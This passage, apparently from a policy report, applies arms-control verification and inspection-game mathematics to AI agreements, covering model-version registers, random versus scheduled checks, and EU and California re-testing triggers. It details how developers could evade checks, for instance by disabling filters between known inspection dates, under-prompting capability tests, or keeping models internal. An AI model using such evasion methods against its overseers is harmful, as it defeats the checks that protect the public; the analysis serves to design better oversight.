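Each side used the other's notifications to work out what to look for. If Russia reported that a missile had gone into storage, American analysts could look for the move in satellite images. Those images don't show how many warheads are inside a missile, but notifications also helped analysts estimate warhead counts. When a submarine entered a long overhaul and its crew unloaded the missiles, all the warheads on them left the deployed total. An analyst who knew the last declared loads could estimate the drop.

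Tracking weapons through notifications worked only while the last declared warhead loads were still roughly right. If Russia had added warheads to missiles that stayed in their silos, it would have had no movement to report, and little would have been visible to satellites. The State Department therefore described most notifications as a way to improve verification "especially in combination with on-site inspections". Notifications also did little to reveal hidden missiles, because a government hiding a missile would not report moving it.

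Small changes mattered because Russia was close to the limit on deployed warheads. It declared 1,474 in March 2022, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces Under New START*. Its final declaration, for September 2022, listed 1,549, which was 75 more and one below the limit.

Even without inspections, data or notifications, the State Department had high confidence that Russia had not gone far above the limits in 2024. But it thought that Russia may have exceeded the warhead limit by a small number for part of the year, and it could not certify compliance. It also acknowledged that restoring all three would not have removed all the uncertainty.

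Nearly two years after the data stopped, the US government could still use the old record and satellites to rule out a large breach, though not a small one. It accepted this limit, and told Congress that it had not determined that Russia's non-compliance threatened American security.

### Inspectors at the factory gate

Earlier treaties had dealt with omission more directly, by keeping inspectors at factories year-round. The 1987 INF Treaty banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km. The banned Soviet SS-20 had a first stage that looked much like that of the SS-25, a longer-range missile that remained legal, and the Soviet factory at Votkinsk had assembled both. Satellites could not reliably distinguish the two missiles inside their canisters, so the United States stationed inspectors at the factory's gate. Soviet and later Russian inspectors monitored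 a rocket-motor plant in Utah in the same way.

START I kept the idea, which the State Department's *Definitions Annex* for that treaty calls "continuous monitoring" and describes as the inspection of containers, launch canisters and similar items. The Votkinsk inspectors had to check anything leaving the factory that was big enough to hold a missile of the relevant kind, but they did not need to roam the factory or see how it built missiles.

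The American inspectors left Votkinsk when START I expired in December 2009, and they did not return under New START, which relied instead on the 48 hours' notice, the identifiers and the satellites. Russia was rid of an unwelcome foreign presence, and the United States still learned when each declared missile left the plant. But an inspector at the gate can also see an undeclared missile, which would not appear in a notification. A satellite may detect such a missile if it passes over at the right moment and the sky is clear enough.

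Permanent monitoring covers only the site where inspectors are stationed, so those at Votkinsk could learn nothing about a second, secret factory. It makes most sense when few places can build the weapon and everything they build has to leave through an exit that inspectors can watch.

### A register of AI model versions

An AI agreement could copy much of this system. Developers would give each model version its own identifier and report when they deployed, changed or withdrew it. Every few months they would send a complete list of versions, which inspectors would compare with the previous list and the reports in between. Inspectors would also check randomly chosen entries against the models running.

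The number of release reports looks manageable. Anthropic's five releases in 124 days, described earlier, come to about 15 a year. Twenty developers releasing at that pace would send about 300 reports a year, while the two governments in New START exchanged an average of roughly 2,000 notifications a year. Changes to tools and filters would add many more reports, so the agreement would also need a threshold for reporting them.

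The identifier would be less useful for AI models than for missiles, however. A missile's serial number belongs to one object in one place, so finding it somewhere else is evidence of an error. But a developer can run identical copies of a model in a dozen data centres at once, all correctly sharing the same number. A test result also holds only for a particular set of tools, computing time and filters, so the register entry should describe those too. Confirming that the running model matches its entry is a separate technical problem.

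Deciding when a model should enter the register is also harder. A missile has to leave the factory, which satellites can detect, but a developer can finish training a model and let its own staff use it the same afternoon without any visible sign. The closest equivalent to the inspectors at Votkinsk would be monitoring software on the systems through which developers put models into use, logging every version that passes through. This would catch an unreported version on those systems, but not one that someone copied out over an ordinary network connection, because that copy would bypass the monitored systems.

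Exhibitions of new types would also work well for AI models. Inspectors could examine a substantially changed model before its public release, as the Americans saw Avangard before it went on duty. Defining a substantial change would be harder. The 3% rule worked because a missile's size, stages and fuel limit how much it can carry and how far, and because nobody can lengthen a missile quickly. A model's most easily measured feature is its number of weights, and fine-tuning can change the model without changing that number.

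Inspecting a missile also gives a clearer result than testing a model. Inspectors who count four reentry vehicles on a missile know how many it carries. When a model fails a dangerous task, it may lack the ability, or the testers may have prompted it poorly or given it too little time. Inspectors can use a register to see that a model has changed and which earlier test no longer applies, but they have to run a new test to find out what the change did.

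An out-of-date register would be more dangerous for AI than it was for missiles. A few extra warheads among 1,550 made little difference to the balance between two huge arsenals, but one unreported change to a model, such as switching off the filter that blocks questions about nerve agents, could be the entire violation. A register for AI models would therefore need to rule out small unreported changes as well as large ones.

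Under New START, Russia and the United States reported to each other, so when Russia stopped, the United States could retaliate by withholding its own reports. If states and their AI developers reported to an international body instead, one country's withdrawal would leave the register incomplete, but the body could still receive everyone else's reports. Other countries might also stop in protest, but they would have a reason to keep reporting, because stopping would put their own models' clearance at risk.

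## What does the mathematics of inspection say about fixed, random and triggered checks?

New START allowed each side 18 inspections a year, and the Chemical Weapons Convention allows at most two a year at many chemical plants. Whether so few inspections are enough depends partly on when inspectors come and how well the other side can predict their visits. Mathematicians have studied this problem since the early 1960s, when the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency commissioned some of the first studies.

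An inspection game is a mathematical model in which an inspector who cannot check everything faces a state or company that might gain by breaking the rules and can choose when and where to do so. In factory quality control, by contrast, faults occur by accident. In *Inspection games in arms control*, Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues (1996) describe the ideal result as an inspection scheme that leads the state or company to comply.

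### How likely detection has to be

Suppose a state gains *G* from a violation that nobody detects, loses *L* if inspectors detect it, and gets nothing either way if it complies. If the chance of detection is *p*, a violation brings it (1 − *p*)*G* − *pL* on average. That is less than zero, so complying is better, when

*p > G / (G + L)*

*Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) derives this condition in a slightly different form. If a violation is worth $100 million and the penalty is $300 million, the chance of detection has to exceed 25% to deter it. If the penalty is only $25 million, the chance has to exceed 80%. With no penalty, even certain detection gives the state no reason to comply. North Korea came close to that case in 1993, when inspectors had caught its false declaration and the Security Council imposed no penalty.

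Avenhaus also applies the idea to ticket inspections on Munich's public transport. If a ticket costs €3 and the fine is €60, dodging the fare no longer saves money on average once inspectors check more than one passenger in 20. He found that Munich's actual figures roughly fitted the formula, but in 1997 the city treasurer complained that fines covered only about half of what the inspectors cost. Avenhaus thought this was partly because regular fare dodgers recognised the inspectors and got away before the check. So *p* has to be the chance of catching someone who is trying to avoid inspection, which may be much lower than the average chance of catching a passenger.

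The condition also assumes that the other side weighs gains against losses. *Treaty Verification with an Uncertain Partner* (Weissenberger, 1991) divides treaty partners into those who would comply anyway, those who would violate anyway, and those who can be deterred by the threat of detection. A higher *p* changes behaviour only in the last group, although it also helps inspectors catch determined violators.

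### How many items to check

Dresher (1962), in *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements*, studied an inspector who may examine only a fixed number of items from an assembly line, or of seismic events under a nuclear test ban. The simplest version of this problem has a short solution. Suppose a state declares *N* items and has falsified *d* of them, and inspectors check *n* at random. Any one falsified item escapes with probability 1 − *n*/*N*, so all of them escape with a probability of about (1 − *n*/*N*)^*d*. If the inspectors will accept a chance β of missing them all, they need to check

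*n = N(1 − β^(1/d))*

Suppose 5 of 100 items are falsified and the inspectors accept a 5% chance of missing all five. Then β^(1/*d*) is 0.05^(1/5), or about 0.55, so they have to check 100 × (1 − 0.55), or about 45 items. The formula is an approximation, but an exact calculation also gives 45.

The number of items inspectors have to check depends heavily on how many the state has falsified. If it has falsified only one of the 100, inspectors have to check 95 to get the same assurance. If it has falsified 50 out of 1,000, they have to check only about 58, because one item in 20 is falsified.

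Deterring cheating can take far fewer checks than detecting it with near certainty. In the example with a $300 million penalty, a detection chance just over 25% was enough to deter the state, and inspectors can reach that by checking six of the 100 items. But if the state cheats anyway, six checks will miss all five falsified items almost three times in four.

Random sampling is poor at finding one bad item among many, so inspectors checking a register of AI model versions would also need a way to tell which entries deserve a closer look.

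### Keeping a visit in reserve

Dresher's model can also describe inspections over time. Suppose an inspector makes one inspection in two months, and the state sees whether it happened in the first month. The state gains one point for an undetected violation and loses one point for a detected violation.

If the inspector always comes in the same month, the state can safely violate in the other. Choosing the month by coin toss is better, but the state can still gain by waiting to see whether the inspector comes in the first month. Half the time the inspector does, and the state can then safely violate in the second. Otherwise, the state knows the inspection is still to come and complies, so waiting earns it half a point on average.

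The inspector does best by coming in the first month only one time in three. If the state violates at once, it gains a point two times in three and loses one the third time, an average of a third of a point. If it waits, it gets its free month one time in three, which is also worth a third of a point. Random timing therefore doesn't have to mean equal odds for every month. The inspector benefits from holding the visit back, because once it has been used the state can violate without being caught.

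A state can exploit any known quota once inspectors have used it up. If a chemical plant has had its two permitted visits by June, its operator knows that no routine inspectors will return that year. An inspectorate can avoid this by sometimes saving a visit for late in the year, or by setting no fixed quota for each site.

In 1966 the mathematician Michael Maschler added that an inspector can gain by announcing the odds of a visit in advance and sticking to them, while keeping the dates secret. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) shows that the other side would sometimes cheat without the announcement, but with it will comply as long as the inspector has inspections left, even though the odds are the same in both cases. The inspectorate is the side that can credibly commit in this way, since a state can hardly announce when it plans to cheat.

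### What surprise is worth

Detection may also come too late to be useful, so the IAEA sets timeliness goals. Suppose inspectors make one interim check each year and a full year-end check that always finds any violation. A cheat who knows that the interim check comes at midyear can start just after either check and go undetected for about 182 days.

In 1982 Harvey Diamond worked out the best random timing for an interim check that the cheater cannot see. *Inspection Games over Time* (Avenhaus and Krieger, 2020) gives a formula for it. The inspector draws a random number *u* between 0 and 1 and makes the check after a fraction 1 − e^(−*u*) of the year, where e is about 2.718. If *u* is 0.5, the check falls on about day 144. The check never falls later than about day 231.

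A cheat who starts on the first day will face the interim check 134 days later on average. One who waits until day 231, by which time the interim check has always taken place, has 134 days until the year-end check. Any start between those dates gives the same average, so the cheat cannot improve on 134 days, which is 1/e of a year. The inspector gains nothing by making the interim check later than day 231, because the year-end check will catch anyone who starts after that in under 134 days.

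| Interim checks a year | Evenly spaced, dates known: longest delay | Random and unseen: average delay |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 182 days | 134 days |
| 2 | 122 days | 78 days |
| 3 | 91 days | 55 days |

The table gives the longest delay for fixed checks but the average for random ones, because a cheat who knows the dates can get the longest delay every time. Random timing lowers the average delay but allows some longer ones. If a cheat starts on day 37, there is about a 10% chance that the interim check has already happened, which would leave almost 11 months before the next one. If a violation becomes disastrous after six months, a fixed check at the midpoint might be better.

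The benefit also depends on the cheat not noticing the interim check. Rothenstein and Zamir (2002), in *Imperfect Inspection Games Over Time*, call such a check "silent". A team of inspectors at a factory gate is not silent, and if the cheat can wait for the team to leave before starting, evenly spaced checks are again the best the inspector can do, and one interim check gives an average delay of half a year. A silent check would be easier with an AI model that is on sale, because inspectors could test it through an ordinary customer account without the developer knowing.

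Diamond assumed that a check never misses an ongoing violation. For one silent check that misses with probability β, Avenhaus and Krieger give an expected delay of 1/e^(1−β) of a year. If the check misses 30% of the time, the delay is 181 days, about the same as with a perfect check on a known date, so a better test can shorten the delay as much as better timing can.

Shorter delays also help deterrence. If a cheat gains $1 million for every day before detection, the penalty needed to deter cheating is more than $182 million with the fixed midpoint but only more than $134 million with silent random timing. The inspector doesn't need to know these sums to choose a date. Avenhaus and Krieger show that, in many of these games, the timing that works best against someone certain to cheat also deters anyone who can be deterred.

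### A violation that lasts 30 days

The analysis so far assumes that the year-end check always finds the violation. But a developer could switch off an AI model's filters in March and restore them in April, leaving nothing for an inspector to find in December. Under some treaties, detection may also be useful only if it happens within a fixed period. *Timely inspection and deterrence* calls the longest acceptable period the "critical time".

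If checks take place every 90 days on known dates, the developer can switch the filters off the day after a check and restore them 30 days later, two months before the next check. The chance of detection is then zero, however good the test is.

Now suppose the inspectorate decides at random each morning whether to check that day, with a 1 in 90 chance that it will. This still averages one check every 90 days. The chance of no check during the 30 days of the violation is (89/90)^30, or about 72%, so inspectors catch it about 28% of the time. Past checks don't help the developer predict the next one, because the odds of a check tomorrow are the same whether the last one was yesterday or six months ago.

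A fixed 90-day schedule with a secret starting date would do slightly better, catching 33% of such violations, but only until the developer notices two checks 90 days apart.

The lottery, which misses 72% of violations, can be combined with a trigger, such as a gap in the developer's change log or complaints from customers. If the trigger leads to a check in time for 60% of violations, and does so independently of the lottery, the two together miss 0.72 × 0.40, or about 29%, of violations and catch the other 71%.

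| Checks | Chance of catching a 30-day violation | Penalty needed to deter it |
|---|---|---|
| Every 90 days, dates known | 0% | No penalty is enough |
| Random, same average rate | 28% | More than 2.5 times the gain |
| Random, plus the trigger | 71% | More than 0.4 times the gain |

Inspectors would need about 15 random checks a year, instead of four, to reach 71% without the trigger. The trigger saves about 11 random checks a year but adds one check each time it goes off.

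These figures depend on several assumptions:

- **A check recognises the violation.** This is the most doubtful assumption for AI, since a dangerous model can pass if the testers prompt it badly. If a check recognises only 70% of violations, the combined figure falls from 71% to about 54%. If every check has the same blind spot, it falls to 50%.
- **The trigger is independent.** A developer that knows what sets off the trigger may choose a violation that doesn't. The 60% could then drop to almost nothing, leaving only the 28% from random checks.
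- **The violation lasts 30 days.** If the developer needs only three days, the lottery catches it about 3% of the time.
- **The inspectors come at once.** If a team takes a week to arrive and the developer knows it is coming, the developer can restore the filters first.

The independence assumption is a good reason to keep random checks even if the trigger looks much more productive. Random checks don't need a clue, so they can find problems that the trigger's designers didn't think of, provided the test works. Checks on fixed dates known in advance are more useful for things that a developer cannot quickly fix or hide, such as missing records.

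### The cost of false alarms

Inspectors can also accuse someone who has done nothing wrong. This is unlikely when they only count warheads, but it is a risk with any measurement that varies by chance. For example, in a test of weapons uplift that compares two groups of volunteers, one group may happen to contain more able people.

Suppose inspectors test 300 AI models a year and three are dangerous. If the test detects 90% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones, it will flag about 18, of which about 15 are harmless. Withdrawing all 18 would be very expensive. Retesting those 18 with an independent test that has the same error rates would probably clear all but one of the 15 harmless models, but it would increase the chance of clearing a dangerous one.

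False alarms also weaken deterrence, because a state that complies still risks an accusation. If a false alarm costs it *F* and happens with probability *a*, the condition becomes

*p > (G + aF) / (G + L)*

With the earlier $100 million gain and $300 million penalty, a 10% risk of a false alarm that costs $40 million raises the required chance of detection only from 25% to 26%. False alarms may affect the inspector more. An inspector who expects a state to comply has little reason to run a check that can produce only an embarrassing mistake. But if the inspector skips the check, the state has a reason to cheat. Avenhaus shows that the inspector can solve this problem by committing to check every time and announcing how sensitive the test will be. This is Maschler's idea again, and it supports making some checks compulsory for the inspectorate.

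A false alarm can also reveal when a surprise check took place. In Rothenstein and Zamir's model the inspector has only one silent check, so after a false alarm the cheat knows the check is over and does best to start cheating at once. They assume that further investigation will show whether an alarm was justified. That might be difficult with an AI model, because the investigation could just be more tests with the same weaknesses.

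In *Unannounced Interim Inspections*, Avenhaus and Krieger (2011) studied surprise visits to nuclear plants in the European Union and found that false alarms would hardly change the best times to inspect. They concluded that planners could ignore false alarms when choosing dates.

### Three inspections or seven

The calculations above show what a given number of checks can achieve, but someone still has to decide how much is enough. In early 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismologists could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so some suspicious tremors would need to be inspected on site. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) recounts that Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year and the United States asked for seven.

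To illustrate the difference, suppose that instruments recorded 100 unexplained tremors a year and that five were secret tests. If inspectors chose tremors at random, three visits would have a 14% chance of finding at least one test, and seven visits a 31% chance. Three visits would deter the tests if the Soviet Union's loss from exposure were more than about six times its gain from testing, and seven would if the loss were more than about 2.2 times the gain. Real inspectors would have done better by picking the most suspicious tremors. Seismologists could not have measured how much the Soviet Union valued a secret test or feared exposure.

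Daley argues that both numbers, three and seven, were political judgments about how much uncertainty each government should accept. More visits would have given more assurance, but also more opportunities for spying. Disagreements over inspection procedures and the treaty's wording also stood in the way. The treaty the two sides signed later that year did not cover underground tests, which would have required on-site inspections.

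The IAEA later faced a similar difficulty when some of its administrators wanted one technical standard for states with different incentives to cheat. Avenhaus and Krieger report that Carl Bennett, an American statistician, said they were "looking for a technical solution of a political problem". Requiring the same detection probability for every state won't deter them all equally, even if it looks fair, because some may have more to gain from a bomb or less to fear from sanctions.

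Daley expects disputes over AI like those over a nuclear test ban, including how large a secret training run inspectors must be able to detect, with what probability and how quickly. Opponents of a test ban could correctly point out that a large underground cavity would muffle an explosion, but how easily a state could do this in practice depended on uncertain assumptions about geology and construction. Opponents of an AI treaty could likewise treat every imaginable evasion as proof that inspection is useless. Daley therefore suggests that governments jointly test what monitoring can detect before their negotiating positions harden. Scientists spent two decades on such work before the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, but he warns that AI changes too quickly for governments to take that long again.

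## Which changes to an AI model should have to be reported or tested again?

A trigger for re-verification has to pick out the few changes that matter. Lawmakers and AI companies have tried seven kinds of trigger: training computation, elapsed time, measured capability, release, internal use, changes to tools or filters, and incidents.

### What the rules require now

The EU has the most detailed rules. Its AI Act covers general-purpose models, and a developer can show compliance by following the safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) (the EU Code). Following the code is optional, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains. The Act's rules for these models have applied since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission could begin enforcing them a year later. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI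 have signed the code, according to *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk on the research organisation FAR.AI's website.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, is compulsory. It took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm ZwillGen. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, and its heavier duties apply only to developers with yearly revenue above $500 million.

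| Event | EU Code | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Release of a new model | Full risk assessment before release, with a report to the EU's AI Office | Public report before or at release |
| Change to a released model | New assessment before the change reaches the market, if it undermines the case that the risks are acceptable | Public report before or at release of a "substantially modified version" |
| Passage of time | Updated report at least every six months for a developer's most capable models, with exceptions | Yearly review of the developer's safety framework |
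| Use inside the company | Lighter tests at trigger points that the developer chooses | Confidential summary of risk assessments every three months, or on another reasonable schedule |
| Incident | First report within 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
| Change to the safety framework | Copy to the AI Office within five business days | Publication within 30 days, with reasons, if the change is material |

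Both texts depend on a phrase that somebody has to interpret. The EU Code requires a developer to update its report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that its justification for accepting the risks "has been materially undermined". One example is a material change in the model's "capabilities, propensities, and/or affordances". Propensities are what the model tends to do, and affordances are what its surroundings allow it to do, such as run code.

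The California Legislature did not define "substantially modified". Each large developer's safety framework, which sets out how it manages catastrophic risks, must explain how the developer decides when a modification is substantial. The developer therefore sets the criteria for when it must report, even if it wants to avoid reporting.

Those frameworks tend to be vague. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the frameworks of 12 companies against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%. Most companies used phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" even for decisions as serious as pausing development, and some weakened their commitments between versions without clear justification. The scores measure written promises against a demanding standard,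 so a company may do better or worse in practice.

A company that breaks its own framework risks a fine of up to $1 million per violation under California's law, but a promise to act "as appropriate" is hard to break. The fine is also small. Suppose that skipping a report lets a company launch early and earn an extra $10 million. By the deterrence formula for inspection games, a $1 million fine would deter the company only if the chance of detection exceeded 10/11, or about 91%. Damage to the company's reputation would add to the penalty, so the required chance is probably lower.

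### Training computation

Regulators like to use computation as a measure because they can set a threshold before a model exists and developers can track how much they have used. SB 53 counts the original training run together with any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. If a developer uses 9 × 10^25 operations to train a model and another 2 × 10^25 to improve it, the total is 1.1 × 10^26 and the law applies. This prevents developers from avoiding the law by stopping the original run just below the threshold and then continuing to train the model under another name.

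The European thresholds are lower. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) explains that the AI Act presumes a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, and that the Commission's guidelines use 10^23 operations as one sign that a model is general-purpose.

These thresholds determine which models the rules cover. They are much less useful for deciding when to test a covered model again, because once a model has passed a threshold, further training doesn't cross it again.

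Companies used to plan new tests around set increases in computing power. In its first framework, from May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to evaluate models after every sixfold increase in "effective compute", which is computing power adjusted for better algorithms, and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning. Under its October 2024 policy, Anthropic used a fourfold increase or six months of accumulated fine-tuning and similar improvements. Both companies have since rewritten these policies.

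A threshold set as a multiple of the original training computation would catch a new base model or a very long run of reinforcement learning. It would miss a new tool, a higher limit on how long the model can work or a looser filter, since none of these requires training. It would also miss short fine-tuning, which can weaken a model's refusals. A fine-tuning run that uses a millionth of the original computation raises the total only from 1 to 1.000001. Gomes points out that fine-tuning can weaken refusals in closed models too, if the developer lets customers fine-tune them. Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a model takes on a developer's duties only if the modification is significant. Gomes argues that the most dangerous modifications need so little computation that they fall below any such threshold.

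A developer would struggle to hide a giant training run, but it could stay under a computation threshold by training a small model to imitate a large one. Such thresholds are best used to decide which runs developers should report before starting them, because passing a threshold is a poor guide to what the finished model can do.

### Measured capability

Inspectors want to know whether a model can help someone build a weapon, so a rise in measured ability is the most natural trigger for reporting or retesting. OpenAI's April 2025 framework took roughly this approach. It covered new or updated deployments with a plausible chance of reaching one of the company's capability thresholds, even if only the conditions of use had changed.

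A capability trigger can detect an improvement whether it came from training, a better search tool or a longer time limit. But someone has to test the model to find out whether it has reached the trigger. The EU Code addresses this with two levels of testing. Developers run lightweight, often automated tests throughout a model's life, at points they define by criteria such as time, training computation, stage of development, number of users or access to tools. If the results are worrying, they widen the assessment or carry out the full one. A sample framework from METR (2025), an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, also sets trigger points for lighter and full evaluations.

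The quick test has to resemble the full one closely enough to warn of changes the full one would find. A multiple-choice chemistry exam might show no change after an update that made the model much better at guiding a beginner through laboratory work. The exam might also miss a loosened filter.

A developer could also keep the score down by giving the model poor instructions or too little time. Scores are hard to compare even when developers test honestly. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) examined more than 100,000 published results for nearly 6,000 models. In 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and scoring rule, at least one basic detail needed to reproduce the result was missing. Where several organisations had reported comparable results, the results differed by more than the paper's 5% threshold about half the time. Different sources also listed the same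 model as "gpt-4", "gpt-4-0613" or "OpenAI GPT-4", which makes it hard to be sure that two scores belong to the same version.

Most of these were ordinary benchmarks, and a treaty could require better records. It would need to, because a score could rise a few points just because the prompt changed. Inspectors should therefore fix the settings at the first test and use the same settings when they rerun the cheap test. If the developer has since raised users' limits, inspectors should also run the test under the new limits.

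### Changed tools, changed filters and configuration drift

Changes to tools and filters are the easiest to make. They are also among the easiest to leave out of a report, because they require no training run that others could detect.

The EU Code's examples of changes that can require a new assessment include access to additional tools and more computation per answer, but not changes to filters. Loosening a filter would still meet the Code's general test if the developer had relied on the old filter when it judged the risks acceptable. Safeguards that have become materially less effective are also a ground for reviewing the whole safety framework. California's wording is weaker, because a developer could argue that a filter is a separate program and that loosening it does not modify the "frontier model".

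Small changes that each look unimportant can add up to configuration drift, where the system in use gradually becomes different from the one that was tested. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn in *Frontier AI Auditing* that drift and other changes can make an accurate audit conclusion misleading within days or weeks.

Suppose a treaty allows a model to raise volunteers' success at a stand-in task by at most 10 percentage points, and a test in January finds a rise of 2 points. The developer then makes five updates, each adding 2 points. If the rule requires a new test only when an update adds at least 3 points to the previous version, none of the updates triggers a test, and the model ends at 12 points, above the limit. If the rule instead compares each version with the last one that inspectors fully tested, the second update triggers a test, when the model is at 6 points and still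 within the limit.

Brundage and colleagues propose that an audit should state the conditions on which its conclusion depends, such as the model version, the safety settings and how users access the model. Automated monitoring would compare the running system with those conditions. If something material changed, the certificate would be flagged or downgraded until auditors had reviewed it. They cite precedents in information security, where certified organisations must continuously maintain their controls, and in aviation, where a company must seek an amended approval if a change means it no longer meets the requirements.

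Monitoring can show that a setting has changed, but people still have to decide whether the change matters. Brundage and colleagues observe that there is no consensus on what should trigger re-certification, such as how large a change in capability would have to be. AI has no figure comparable to the customary thresholds financial auditors use to decide when an error is material, or to the 3% rule New START applied to a missile's dimensions.

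One fixed figure might not be desirable anyway. In the example, a small update that inspectors could ignore in a model at 2 points might push a model at 9 points over the limit of 10. A better rule would compare the likely effect of a change with how far below the limit the model scored in its last test. Developers would also have a reason to stay well below the limit, since they would face fewer tests.

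### Reopening only part of an evaluation

After a material change, inspectors may need to repeat only part of their work. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, argues that an update requires rechecking only those links in an argument whose object, conditions or assumptions it changes. He bases this on "projectibility", the question of whether evidence from observed cases justifies a claim about cases not yet observed.

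Reynolds describes an evaluation as a chain of such claims. Wherever two claims join, the evaluator has to check whether the studies behind them concern the same system, kind of case, conditions, outcome and period. Two sound studies may not support a conclusion together. For example, a model may do well on legal questions when given the relevant texts, and lawyers may be good at spotting invented citations in its memos. These results don't show that the finished memos are sound, because the model might also have failed to find an important case.

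His main example is an invented law firm that uses an AI assistant for two kinds of employment question. Among 200 memos on termination clauses, one still has a serious defect after a lawyer's review, which meets the firm's limit of 3% with 95% confidence. Among 200 memos on notice periods, 18 have defects, so the assistant fails. If the firm installs a new version of the model, it needs new evidence about the memos, but it can often keep its definition of the task, its rule for choosing cases and its scoring method.

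The same approach works for a finding about weapons uplift. Suppose that inspectors cleared a model on the strength of five claims:

1. The harmless stand-in task is about as hard as the dangerous one.
2. Volunteers with only the open internet complete it 10% of the time.
3. Volunteers with the unfiltered model complete it 30% of the time.
4. The filters block 95% of attempts to get that help.
5. Volunteers with the filtered model complete it 11% of the time.

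| Later change | Claims to test again | Claims that still stand |
|---|---|---|
| The developer loosens a filter | 4 and 5 | 1, 2 and 3 |
| The developer adds a tool that searches scientific papers | 3, 4 and 5 | 1 and 2 |
| The developer replaces the base model | 3, 4 and 5 | 1 and 2 |
| The developer fine-tunes the model on legal contracts | 3 and 4 with a quick test, then 5 if either result moves | 1 and 2 |
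| Another company releases a stronger model that anyone can download | 2 | 1, 3, 4 and 5 |

After the filter is loosened, inspectors would have to repeat the trial with the filtered model, but they could skip the one with the unfiltered model. If the filter now blocks only 80% of attempts, a fifth of the unfiltered model's 20-point advantage might get through, raising success to 10 + 0.2 × 20 = 14%. The true figure could be much higher, because users can rephrase blocked questions and try again.

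Replacing the base model means claim 4 has to be checked again, even if the filter hasn't changed. In a similar case that Reynolds describes, reviewers catch 90% of errors on average but tend to miss the subtler errors that the best systems make. Likewise, a filter that caught an older model's crude answers might miss a newer model's subtler ones.

The last row of the table is a change outside the developer's control. If a downloadable model raises the success rate for volunteers who have only the open internet to 20%, the original model's advantage over them disappears, although that model is no safer than before. Stelling and colleagues found that several companies measure risk relative to their competitors, and warned that this could lead companies to weaken their standards collectively. California partly guards against this because its definition of catastrophic risk leaves out public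 information only if people can get it from a source other than another such model. An AI treaty could do something similar by not letting the comparison group use any AI model.

If inspectors reuse old results and compare this month's volunteers with a group they tested a year ago, any difference might come from the people rather than the model. Inspectors could limit this problem by retesting a small comparison group each time.

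The EU Code already allows partial re-evaluation, since a developer doesn't have to repeat parts of an earlier assessment that are "still appropriate". But the developer makes that judgement first, and it saves money by reopening as little as possible. Reynolds would have evaluators write down in advance which events reopen which claims. If a provider won't reveal enough about an update to show what changed, he would narrow the authorisation or make it conditional. His argument is theoretical and the figures in his law firm example are invented, so nobody yet knows how much testing his method would save.

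The threshold should probably be low for reporting a change and higher for testing the model again. An engineer might take ten minutes to report that a filter has changed, and inspectors need that report to work out which claims still hold. A new trial with volunteers, by contrast, might take weeks.

### Release, internal use and the calendar

Release is a convenient trigger because it has a definite date and because a developer that wants to release a model has a strong reason to finish any test required first. Companies also already test models and publish reports on them at launch, so a new testing or reporting requirement can fit into that process.

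That convenience has drawbacks. AI companies are usually in a hurry to launch, so staff are under pressure to rush any task that could delay a launch, even if quality suffers. Safety researchers may drop more useful work to complete a report in a few days.

A duty tied to release also leaves out models used only inside the company. A company's staff, or AI agents working for them, may use a powerful model for months before any customer does, and a thief could copy its weights during that time. If testing before release is onerous enough, a company may choose to use its best model only internally.

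Under SB 53, a developer does not "deploy" a model when it gives outsiders access mainly to develop or evaluate it. The exemption is reasonable because independent testers need access before a launch, but a company could quietly avoid a release duty by giving a model to dozens of business partners for a long "evaluation".

Reports on a fixed calendar avoid some of this. A developer could report every quarter on all the models it uses, including internal ones much more capable than anything on sale. No launch would depend on the report, so the developer would have less reason to rush it. The quarterly summaries in SB 53 are a modest version of this, though the developer may propose a different schedule. The public will not see the results. Lawmakers removed these internal assessments from the bill's public disclosure requirements, according to an analysis for the California Legislature.

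A fixed reporting schedule can let a risky model run before anyone has checked it. A model deployed the day after a quarterly report could operate for about 90 days before the next one. If deployment dates were spread evenly through the quarter, the average wait would be about 45 days. Until the next report, people would be relying on a test of an older model as evidence about the new one.

That can be reasonable if progress is steady and the developer keeps a safety margin. Suppose a model's score on a dangerous task rises by 15 points a year, about the recent pace of Epoch AI's general index. It would gain just under 4 points in a quarter, so a margin of 5 points would be enough. If the pace doubled, the model would gain 7.5 points and exceed the margin before the next report. Progress in AI also comes in jumps, and a single new model could exceed the margin on its first day.

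The EU Code combines the two approaches. A developer must complete the full assessment before a deliberate, material change reaches the market, and must update the report on its most capable models every six months. It can skip the six-monthly update if the relevant features of the model have not changed, if it will release a more capable model within a month, or if it can show that the model is about as safe as one already assessed, or safer. The AI Office may also let a developer acting in good faith deliver its full report up to 15 business days late, as long as it provides an interim version without delay.

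Letting developers file the paperwork a few weeks after launch is a sensible way to avoid rushed work, but they must finish the assessment before launch. For internal models, a developer could run a short automated test before staff begin using a new version, then submit the detailed report on the regular schedule.

### Incidents and why notices need deadlines

An incident can expose a danger that every earlier test missed or a change that the developer never reported. But by then something has already gone wrong, and a developer can avoid reporting the incident by not looking for a link to its model, by classifying the incident as minor, or by investigating for months before reaching a conclusion.

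The EU Code sets four deadlines for a first report, counted from the day the developer learns that its model was involved:

- Two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.
- Five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of a model's weights.
- Ten days for a death.
- Fifteen days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or for a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights.
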